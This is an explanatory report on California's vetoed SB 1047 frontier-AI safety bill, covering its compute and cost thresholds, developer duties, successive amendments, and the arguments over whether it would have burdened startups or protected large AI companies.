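# SB 1047 and startups: would California's AI safety bill have protected large companies from competition?

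## What SB 1047 would have required, and of whom

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of very large artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses had passed it by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it.

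Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about companies far smaller than OpenAI or Google. Opponents said the bill would burden startups and so protect the largest laboratories from competition, while supporters said its thresholds excluded startups. The disagreement depends largely on the bill's definitions, which changed several times in seven months.

### Training compute, fine-tuning and open models

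An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually written as FLOP, for "floating-point operations". It measures the amount of work, not how fast it is done. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test, so it is a convenient trigger for a law whose duties begin that early.

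SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarized the July version of the bill, put the largest training run then known, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25, or half the threshold. The firm estimated that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the most advanced models at about a tenth of the threshold. By either estimate, no existing model reached the threshold in the summer of 2024, though Foley & Lardner expected some to pass it within a year.

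Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, which changes its weights. A company might fine-tune a general model on thousands of contracts so that it drafts better ones. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the effort of the original training. The Assembly committee used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI originally trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). OpenAI advised that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee calculated to be roughly 200,000 tokens, and which is about one part in 65 million of the original training data.

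An open model, often called "open source", is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access. Outsiders can inspect an open model and build on it freely, but they can also alter it for harmful purposes, as the committee pointed out. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot shut down or take back copies on other people's computers, and much of the argument over SB 1047 stems from this.

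### The models and companies in scope

The version that reached the governor is known as the enrolled bill. In it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gave a model two ways to become a "covered model":

- a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million; or
- a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and that computing power cost more than $10 million.

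A model met a test only if it satisfied both parts. "Cost" covered only computing power, not salaries or data. The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of that cost using average market prices for cloud computing when the work began, even if it used its own chips.

At Foley & Lardner's rate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. In 2024, the operation count was therefore the harder part of the fine-tuning test to meet, and the $10 million floor would have mattered only once computing got cheaper or the state lowered the count. California's Government Operations Agency would have had to update both operation counts by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

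The bill used the term "covered model derivative" for copies of a covered model that were not themselves new covered models: exact copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned below the threshold. It defined the last group as copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this means that a copy fine-tuned for less money is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The dollar phrase is missing from the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024 and appears to be a drafting error made when the $10 million floor was added. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, treats any copy or modified version as a derivative. On either reading, people who fine-tuned a model cheaply would have had no duties under the bill. The wording affects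 only how far the original developer would have been responsible for their copies.

Nearly all the bill's duties applied to the "developer", a term it defined more narrowly than the software industry does. A developer was a person or organization that trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the second threshold. Writing software that used a covered model did not make anyone a developer.

People in the debate often said "startups" or "small companies" without saying which, and four quite different businesses go by those names.

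Some startups train their own large models from scratch. Such a company would have been a developer, with every duty in the bill, if a training run used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Below either threshold, it would have had no duties under the bill, however capable its model was.

Others fine-tune a larger company's model for a particular trade or task. They would have become developers only if that model was itself a covered model and their own fine-tuning passed both parts of the second test. Nathan Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a company would have to reach the whole threshold by itself, so earlier fine-tuning of an open model by other people would not count against it. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and wrote as an advocate for it.

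Many companies build products on AI models without changing the weights. A tutoring app or a tool for reading medical records, for example, might send requests to another company's model or run an unaltered open one. Under the bill, a copy of a covered model combined with the company's software would have counted as a covered model derivative, but this would not have given the company any duties.

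The bill also reached some companies that supply large developers but train no models themselves. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a "computing cluster" had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it meant to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. A cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to qualify. At full capacity, a machine of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, so the definition applied to large data center equipment. A developer's contractors and subcontractors had a much lighter obligation. They could not stop employees from reporting safety concerns or violations to the state, or punish them for doing so. The section-by-section summary lists cluster operators and contractors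 as the only groups besides developers with any obligations, but auditors also faced penalties for knowingly misstating material facts in their reports.

### What a developer had to do

The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did the same; or other harm of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled.

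A developer would have met its main duties in roughly this order:

1. Before training began, it had to write and put into effect a safety and security protocol, its plan for managing the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, deal with the chance that someone would later modify the model to make it more dangerous, and be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a copy. It could black out trade secrets and the like, though the state attorney general could ask for the full version.
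2. Also before training, it needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training run and to every copy of the model under its own control. Alongside this came cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse.
3. Before using the model commercially or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it.
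4. Every year from 1 January 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor to examine its compliance, and publish the report with similar redactions.
5. Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and then annually, it had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.
6. If a safety incident occurred, it had 72 hours from learning of it to tell the attorney general. Theft of the weights was one example, and a model acting on its own without a user's request was another, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

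The bill would also have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or putting it to commercial use, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care a sensible person would take in the same position. The bill listed factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether a developer had met that standard, including how its protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. It largely let developers choose their own tests and safeguards. The attorney general could have enforced the duties through civil suits, and the largest penalties would have depended on the cost of the training compute.

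The bill's shutdown, cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. The duties to test and install safeguards also covered derivatives outside the developer's control, including ones that other people might make later.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry. It called for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, but that work would have started only if a later state budget paid for it.

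### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the introduced bill to the enrolled one. The changes that matter most for startups came in June and August.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | What the text contained or what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Covers models above 10^26 operations or with similar performance, with no dollar test. Developers may escape most duties by certifying that a model is safe (from April, the "limited duty exemption"). Creates a Frontier Model Division. Certifications are under penalty of perjury. |
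| 21 May | Senate vote | Passes 32–1, still without a dollar test. |
| 5 June | Amended | Adds the $100 million floor and drops the similar-performance clause. |
| 20 June | Amended | Removes the limited duty exemption, narrows "developer", sets the fine-tuning test at 3 × 10^25 operations with no dollar floor, and makes outside audits compulsory from 2028. |
| 3 July | Amended | Keeps the $100 million floor. The Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause remain. |
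| 19 and 22 August | Amended | Adds the $10 million fine-tuning floor. Removes the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule on uniform pricing. Brings audits forward to 2026. |
| 28 and 29 August | Final votes | The Assembly passes the bill, then the Senate approves the amended text. |
| 29 September | Veto | Newsom returns the bill unsigned. |

The $100 million figure has caused some confusion because it was in circulation before it had legal force. When Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) mentioned it in February, it was only an estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost. The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations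 in 2024. As training methods improved, a much cheaper model might match that performance a few years later. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the clause would cover smaller models over time. In response, the June amendment struck the clause and made the $100 million figure a condition of coverage.

Early drafts called the exemption a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to determine before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one. If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury and avoid the heavier duties. If it could not, it would have to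 put the safeguards in place before training and test the model afterward. The California Legislature's April version renamed this the limited duty exemption, and by June the standard had softened to "reasonable assurance".

The Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a catch-22 because a developer would have to certify the safety of a model it had not yet trained and so could not test. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the requirement was confusing. It also objected that a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky should not exempt some of them entirely. Its amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model faced the full set of duties, and none had to certify a model's safety before training it.

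Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative once the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the compute spent on the original. Two weeks later, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced that percentage. For an original model just over the bill's 10^26 threshold, the new rule was similar, at about 30 percent of the original compute. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division could have reset the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. Because that text set no minimum cost, a low enough threshold would have turned small fine-tuners into developers. The $10 million floor prevented this, and Calvin described it as permanent because no agency could change it.

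Wiener's August amendments, which Calvin's overview announced, also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and allowed civil penalties for breaches of the safety duties only when the breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49–15, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, but FastDemocracy's page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favor. The Senate's final vote was 29–9, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

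Many of the criticisms still in circulation were aimed at earlier versions of the bill. Critics could fairly object in May that it had no dollar threshold, and in July that it had a perjury clause or gave a new agency power over the fine-tuning limit. None of these objections applies to the bill that Newsom vetoed. Some of what people disliked in the spring was still there in August, above all the developer's responsibility for what others might do with copies of its model. Some amendments also added to developers' obligations. Compulsory outside audits were added only in June, and the August amendments that eliminated the Frontier Model Division made them start two years earlier.

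## The case that the bill would have hurt startups

Opponents who spoke for startups generally argued that the bill would hurt even companies that would never pay for the $100 million training runs it targeted. They said that some startups already trained models at that scale and more soon would, and that the legal duties would cost a small company about as much as a large one. Startups too small for the bill to cover would also suffer, they argued, because large developers would stop releasing open models and founders would avoid developing models, leaving fewer sellers for everyone else to buy from. They expected investment and talent to leave California and the largest AI companies to face less competition.

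The arguments about training scale and legal costs matter only if some startups cross the threshold, but the other arguments could be right even if none do. Opponents wrote most of their letters before the August amendments, and some attacked provisions that the Assembly had already removed in June.

### Who spoke for startups

Y Combinator is a San Francisco incubator that funds about 500 startups a year and whose alumni include Airbnb and Dropbox. About half of the companies it supported worked on AI, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). In June 2024 it sent the Assembly a letter opposing the bill, signed by more than 140 AI startup founders. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech", venture investors' term for startups as a political interest distinct from the largest technology companies.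 ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signers objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse, the threshold would soon be arbitrary, the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open models, and the wording was vague.

Lowe described the letter as a grassroots effort that came together in under 48 hours, but the wider campaign was more organized. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) reported that Lowe went through Y Combinator's list of companies and asked those that the bill might affect to write to the Assembly. More than 100 founders came to an event in July, and Lowe circulated a memo about it in Sacramento. Y Combinator's chief executive had asked federal officials for antitrust action against the largest companies and for policies that favored open models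 (Tan, *Why YC went to DC*, 2024). But startups also hope that big companies will buy them, as Bloomberg pointed out, so the two groups' interests overlap.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had money directly at stake. In its letter to Wiener of 2 August, a16z (2024) said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) wrote four days later on behalf of venture investors and the entrepreneurs they support. NVCA (2024) counted more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. Engine (2024), a nonprofit advocacy group that works with thousands of startups and mostly deals with federal policy, sent a letter the same day.

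The best-known individual critic was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who predicted in a *Fortune* commentary that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech" (Li, 2024). Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress took up Li's argument when they opposed the bill, though some AI startups supported it (Fortune, 2024). Li's own AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto (Fortune, 2024), and a16z was one of its backers (Lovely, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*).

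### Startups that might cross the threshold

Supporters usually answered the startup objection by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold. a16z called that figure "largely meaningless". It argued that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and that several companies in its own portfolio had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Money raised for training is a looser measure than the bill's test, which counted only the cost of the computing power used for a particular model.

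The firm also expected the law to reach more companies every year. It cited data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, showing that fewer than 10 models were above 10^23 operations in 2021 and more than 40 were in 2023, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. A startup that trained with 10^24 operations in 2024 and increased its compute at that rate would reach 10^26 in a little over three years. The firm added that three existing models had probably passed 3 × 10^25 operations, whereas none had 16 months earlier. But 3 × 10^25 was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, so passing it would not have made any of the three a covered model.

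The same trend makes computing cheaper, and opponents contradicted one another about the effect. Because a model had to pass both tests to be covered, falling prices would eventually let companies train past 10^26 operations without reaching $100 million. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that a company that trained a covered model would be regulated forever, while a competitor could train a comparable one six months later and face no obligations.

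Engine worried more that the officials who would reset the operation count might lower it as smaller models became more capable, and so cover more and more companies, as happened with the federal income tax. a16z said that the July text set no limits on this power. In June, however, the California State Assembly privacy committee had described limits under which any new figure had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and apply to the AI that posed the greatest risk.

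For startups that the bill did cover, the complaint was about fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers, testing and audits cost every developer $2 million a year. That would be 2 percent of a $100 million training budget but only 0.1 percent of a $2 billion one. This difference shows why Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha 2024). In its letter to Wiener, a16z contrasted large companies' "armies of lawyers" with startups that would have to hire expensive outside counsel and that already spend most of their money on computing power. NVCA made a similar point about staff time, since a startup is often a small team working on a single product.

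Unclear rules would add to the cost of compliance. a16z argued that there were no agreed standards for testing AI safety, so neither a startup nor its auditor could be sure what would pass. Midha asked whether training costs included salaries, data and earlier training runs, and thought that small teams lacked the resources to work this out. The bill's definition of cost partly answered that question.

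Some founders feared prison. The Y Combinator letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener denied this, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* explains that courts were unlikely to read the bill's perjury clause that way because perjury has to be willful. The August amendments removed the clause.

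If no startup ever crossed the threshold, almost all of these costs would disappear. But the signers of the R Street Institute letter expected the proposed Frontier Model Division to examine companies' finances to check that they were not secretly training covered models, which could burden exempt companies too. The Legislature dropped the division in August.

### Startups that build on open models

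Most startups do not train large models. Many adapt open ones, which Engine explained saves them the expensive part of model development and lets them concentrate on their own product. In September, 228 people signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, and several founders who signed described how much they relied on open models. Yuriy Dybskiy of Puma.tech wrote that these models were the only way a small startup could compete with large companies. Cole Roberts of Tulip Trials, a healthcare company, said that it could not do its work without them.

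These companies therefore had reason to care about rules that applied only to developers like Meta. A company that published the weights of a covered model would have kept some responsibility for other people's copies. Li argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model and that liability would make them "pull back and act defensively". The most obvious defensive step is to keep the next model closed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described the loss of open models as opponents' ultimate fear, because startups that could not afford to train their own would be left with nothing. The R Street Institute letter's signers made a more measured case, accepting that the bill banned no existing open model but predicting that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

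Li also objected to the full shutdown requirement, which critics called the "kill switch". Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a program that someone else might delete. By then the June amendments had exempted derivatives outside the developer's control, but a16z maintained that the requirement still applied to every original covered model, whoever controlled it.

The firm raised a related problem that applied to both open and closed models. The attorney general could seek a court order to shut down a covered model, and every startup whose product ran on it could suddenly lose access, even though those startups had no duties under the bill and had done nothing wrong.

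### Engine's argument about incentives

Engine conceded more to the bill's supporters than the other opponents did. It quoted Wiener's statement that the bill would apply to "a very small handful" of developers and agreed that this was accurate for the time being. But it objected that counting the covered companies leaves out how the law would change other companies' decisions.

Startups build their own AI models, adapt open ones or use models made by others. Those that buy models benefit when several companies compete to sell them, because competition holds prices down and improves quality. The bill placed its duties and penalties on the people who make a model rather than those who use it to do harm. In Engine's view, this sent "a clear signal against model development". A company considering whether to train large models could avoid the risk by doing other AI work, or by doing the same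 work outside California. If enough companies did so, fewer would sell models, and the startups that buy them would pay more or get worse ones. Engine called such barriers "regulatory moats", meaning rules whose cost keeps new competitors out and so protects the companies already in the market.

All of this could happen even if the bill covered no startups today. Founders and investors look ahead, and a company that raises money for a model below the threshold may well plan a larger one next. Engine expected that the bill could soon deter startups too. Its reasoning also weakens the reply that the bill would have covered few companies, because the number of covered startups would stay at zero whether the bill scared them away from large training runs or had no effect on them.

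The size of the effect is harder to judge, and Engine didn't estimate how many companies would stay out or how much buyers would lose. Engine objected mainly to a requirement that developers certify a model's safety before training, which it called "guesswork at best", but the Assembly had removed that requirement almost seven weeks earlier. The bill still required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training and included penalties, so some deterrent remained.

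Engine also described computing power as a primary barrier to AI development. It therefore liked the idea of CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, but wanted the state to pursue it through a different bill. But if the price of computing already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier development, legal duties would deter few additional companies.

### Startups that might leave California

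Y Combinator's founders told the Assembly that the bill could "gravely harm" the state's ability to keep AI talent, as Gardiner and Korte reported. NVCA argued that even a slight migration of startups would hurt the state budget, because California was running a deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, wrote in the *Open Letter* that the company had already started moving its corporate offices out of California because of SB 1047. The consultancy Encina Advisors made the most sweeping forecast, concluding that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries would close or leave, according to California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

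The two sides disagreed about whether a company could escape the bill by leaving California. Wiener argued that the bill also covered developers outside the state, so a company would gain nothing by moving its office to Texas. a16z replied that a state's laws normally apply only within its borders, so leaving would work. As a precedent for developers withholding products from a jurisdiction, it cited recent announcements by Apple and Meta that they would not release some AI products in the European Union because of its regulations.

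NVCA's figures show how much California had to lose, but not how many companies had a reason to leave. The $159 billion averages about $38 million for each of the 4,200 startups over more than four years, far less than the cost of one covered training run. Most of those companies would have had no duties under the bill, but they might still have left if they expected stricter laws to follow or if the developers and investors they depended on left first.

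### Less competition for the largest companies

Finally, critics argued that the bill could benefit large companies. Li told Bloomberg Law in June that it "might protect the Big Tech." Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or part of it, shapes a regulation for its own benefit. Midha expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to influence how the state defined training costs, while startups, academics and makers of open models would have no say.

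In the *Open Letter*, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, described a less deliberate way the bill could favor large companies. Chilson wrote that under a "reasonable care" standard, the safest way for a company to avoid liability is to do what everyone else does, and worried that this would discourage new approaches to safety. It would also hold later entrants to the incumbents' habits, whether or not those habits suited a smaller company.

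The claim that the bill would have protected large companies is hard to reconcile with who opposed it. a16z warned that the bill would benefit big tech, but in the same letter cited objections from "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI. Companies can misjudge their interests, or dislike a rule's cost more than they value its protection, but their opposition still needs an explanation. The bill also could have shielded large companies only from competitors that would otherwise have emerged. If no startup would have tried to train a frontier model even without SB 1047, the bill could have protected incumbents from startups mainly through the loss of open models. Meta, the developer that opponents most feared would stop releasing open models, was one of the largest companies in the market.

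## The case that the bill left startups alone

Supporters of SB 1047 thought critics who said it would hurt startups were mistaken about whom it covered. They also argued that startups would benefit from the bill, because tested models would be safer to build on and the state would plan a public computing cluster for small companies and researchers.

### Wiener's letter to Y Combinator and a16z

The fullest statement of this case is Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a public letter to both firms dated 1 July. It came a week after a16z published an open letter, according to Fortune (2024). Wiener mainly argued that the bill required safety testing only for models costing more than $100 million to train, which meant "only large labs, not startups". He added that the bill had this threshold because he had promised not to sweep startups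 in by accident. He had announced the threshold at a town hall, saying "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

No model had reached the threshold by mid-2024, so the claim that the bill did not apply to startups was true at the time. Whether it would have stayed true depends on what counts as a startup. Wiener in effect treated any company able to spend $100 million on a training run as a large lab, but a16z had said that several young companies in its portfolio had raised more than that for training. Wiener repeated the claim in his August reply to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticized the bill (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). He also wrote there that the threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers", a claim that is easier to defend.

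Wiener also argued that the bill would require little new of the large labs, because they had already promised to do this testing in voluntary commitments to the White House and later at a summit in Seoul. He still wanted a law because a company may drop a promise when its leaders change or its competitors get closer. Yoshua Bengio (2024), a Turing Award winner, gave a related reason in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a commentary that Wiener's office helped to place in *Fortune*. He argued that legal duties would "level the competitive playing field". Under voluntary rules, a company that tests carefully bears a cost that a careless rival avoids.

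This argument works well for the companies that promised to test their models. A startup training its first covered model might have made no such promise, so the tests would be new work for it. The bill also required yearly outside audits and signed statements to the attorney general, which a promise to test models doesn't cover.

Wiener pointed out that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, however small, under ordinary tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Only the attorney general could have sued under SB 1047, and a startup below the threshold would have faced the same lawsuits as before. But for covered developers, including any startup that crossed the threshold, the bill was broader than Wiener described. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Under the enrolled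 bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the attorney general could seek penalties for a violation that injured one person, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, and could seek a court order without showing any of these.

Y Combinator had also warned that courts might apply the bill to "pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the two training thresholds ruled this out.

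He was most scornful of the idea that companies would leave, telling the investors that "Miami and Austin are not a thing." He wrote that the bill, like the state's data privacy law, applied to anyone doing business in California, so a lab could escape it only by giving up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. People had predicted an exodus after the privacy law too, and others had declared Miami and Austin the new centers of the technology industry before San Francisco recovered.

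The enrolled bill doesn't contain the words "doing business in California". It defined a developer by what it trained, without mentioning location, so the law's reach would have depended on the general limits of a state's power. a16z attacked the argument on that point. But the dispute matters only for companies that would have had duties under the bill. A startup that trained small models or built on other people's models would have had none, wherever it was based.

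### The committee's view of the burden

Wiener argued mainly that startups fell outside the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which the bill had reached two weeks before his letter, thought that even a startup that crossed the threshold could cope with the requirements. In its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the committee called them "not onerous" and said that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". It reasoned that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

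The committee did not estimate what any of this would cost. It was also unsure whether developers could fulfil one of the duties, which makes it hard to describe that duty as light. A developer would have had to guard against harm from copies that others had fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original training compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, because much smaller amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Its remedy was to let a state agency revise the thresholds from 2027.

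The committee had a stronger argument in the $100 million floor, which only the Legislature could change. The floor answered Engine's fear that officials would keep lowering the operation count, because a startup that spent $5 million training a model would have stayed outside the bill even if they had cut the count a thousandfold.

This protection left a gap in safety, which the committee acknowledged. If computing became cheap enough for a company to train a dangerous model for less than $100 million, the state would have had to pass another law to cover it. A future Legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor, but it could also have regulated startups without SB 1047.

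Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) took a similar view of the burden in August. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that companies would not need a license or permission to train a model. According to TIME, they also considered comparable rules in Europe and China more restrictive.

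### Safer models for companies that build on them

Most startups use models built by others. Notion, which makes productivity software, was the best-known company in that position to support the bill. In a letter to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 16 August, signed by cofounder Simon Last, Notion (2024) said that it "would not face any new burdens" and was not worried about indirect effects from rules on the companies it partnered with. The second statement matters more, because opponents such as Engine had based much of their case on indirect effects.

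Last argued that product makers cannot vouch for models they did not train. For example, a startup that sells a tutoring app running on a large lab's model can check whether the app explains fractions properly. But it usually can't see what data the lab used, and it is unlikely to employ anyone who could judge whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The lab can test for that once, before release, on behalf of every company that will use the model. Last wrote that leaving the whole job to application developers would be "an unrealistic and crippling burden".

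He was answering critics who wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Startups make many AI applications, so rules on applications could easily have cost small companies more than SB 1047 would have. But the Chamber also wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm, which would burden criminals more than app makers. Last replied that using AI to commit crimes was already illegal, and that states check the backgrounds of gun buyers even though murder is a crime.

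The enrolled bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a lab's liability under SB 1047 to its customers. Without that clause, a large lab might have put such a term in its terms of service, and a startup that needed the model would have had little choice but to accept it. The clause covered only liability under the bill itself, and a lab could still have raised its prices, but it would have stopped labs from charging small customers directly for the labs' violations.

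The June version would also have required developers that sold access to a covered model, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish a uniform price schedule. A startup could then have bought access on the same published terms as a much larger customer. Cluster operators could make exceptions for public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial research. Startups were not on that list, so the rule might have stopped operators from giving them discounts. The August amendments removed the pricing rule.

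Notion also argued that if one AI product caused a catastrophe, customers might lose trust in all of them, and lawmakers might respond with "knee-jerk overregulation". Wiener had told the investors much the same in July, warning that the industry could lose its freedom to experiment if public trust collapsed. Such a backlash would hurt small companies that had done nothing to cause it.

This is plausible, but the size of the benefit depends on how likely a catastrophe was and how much the bill would have reduced the risk, and Notion and Wiener didn't try to estimate these. If the large labs were going to run the tests anyway, the bill would have added less safety as well as less cost. Notion also claimed that testing let it build AI into its products with confidence that they were "safe and reliable". But the tests SB 1047 required were for critical harms. They would not have shown whether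 a model invents facts or mishandles a customer's files, which are more likely problems for a maker of office software.

### CalCompute and its missing money

Supporters presented CalCompute as the part of the bill that would actively help startups. Senator Scott Wiener told the Assembly committee that it would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large-scale AI. After the veto, his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, described CalCompute as a source of "low cost access to compute".

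The release also credited the bill with having "established" CalCompute, which overstates what the text did. The enrolled bill called for a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan and for a report to the Legislature by 1 January 2026. The report would have set out:

- what the cluster would cost to build and run, and who might pay for it;
- how to choose the users and projects it would support;
- how to govern it, preferably within the University of California.

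Even this planning would have started only if a state budget funded it, and the Legislature would then have had to find much more money to build the machines. The bill guaranteed neither round of funding, and a startup could not have trained a model on CalCompute without both.

The bill also did not guarantee startups access to CalCompute. In the opening findings, the Legislature said startups should have access to computing power, but the section on CalCompute let the consortium choose the users. The consortium's members would have come from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public-interest groups, technical experts and state agencies, with no seat reserved for a startup.

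After the veto, Wiener put CalCompute into SB 53, a narrower AI safety bill that became law in 2025. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) promoted CalCompute as a "public option" for cloud computing. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* moved the deadline for the report to 1 January 2027 and again made the work depend on an appropriation.

### How many startups agreed

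In an earlier opinion piece for the *Los Angeles Times*, Last had written "as a startup founder" that the bill would not impede Notion's growth. Notion was still privately owned, but it said in its letter that it had more than 100 million users, so it was probably unlike most of the companies that signed Y Combinator's letter.

Other companies supported the bill. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed Imbue and Magic.dev alongside Notion as startups that had backed the bill. The Assembly committee's June list of supporters included several small AI firms, such as Elicit, Depict.ai and General Agents, and many nonprofits and student groups concerned with AI safety.

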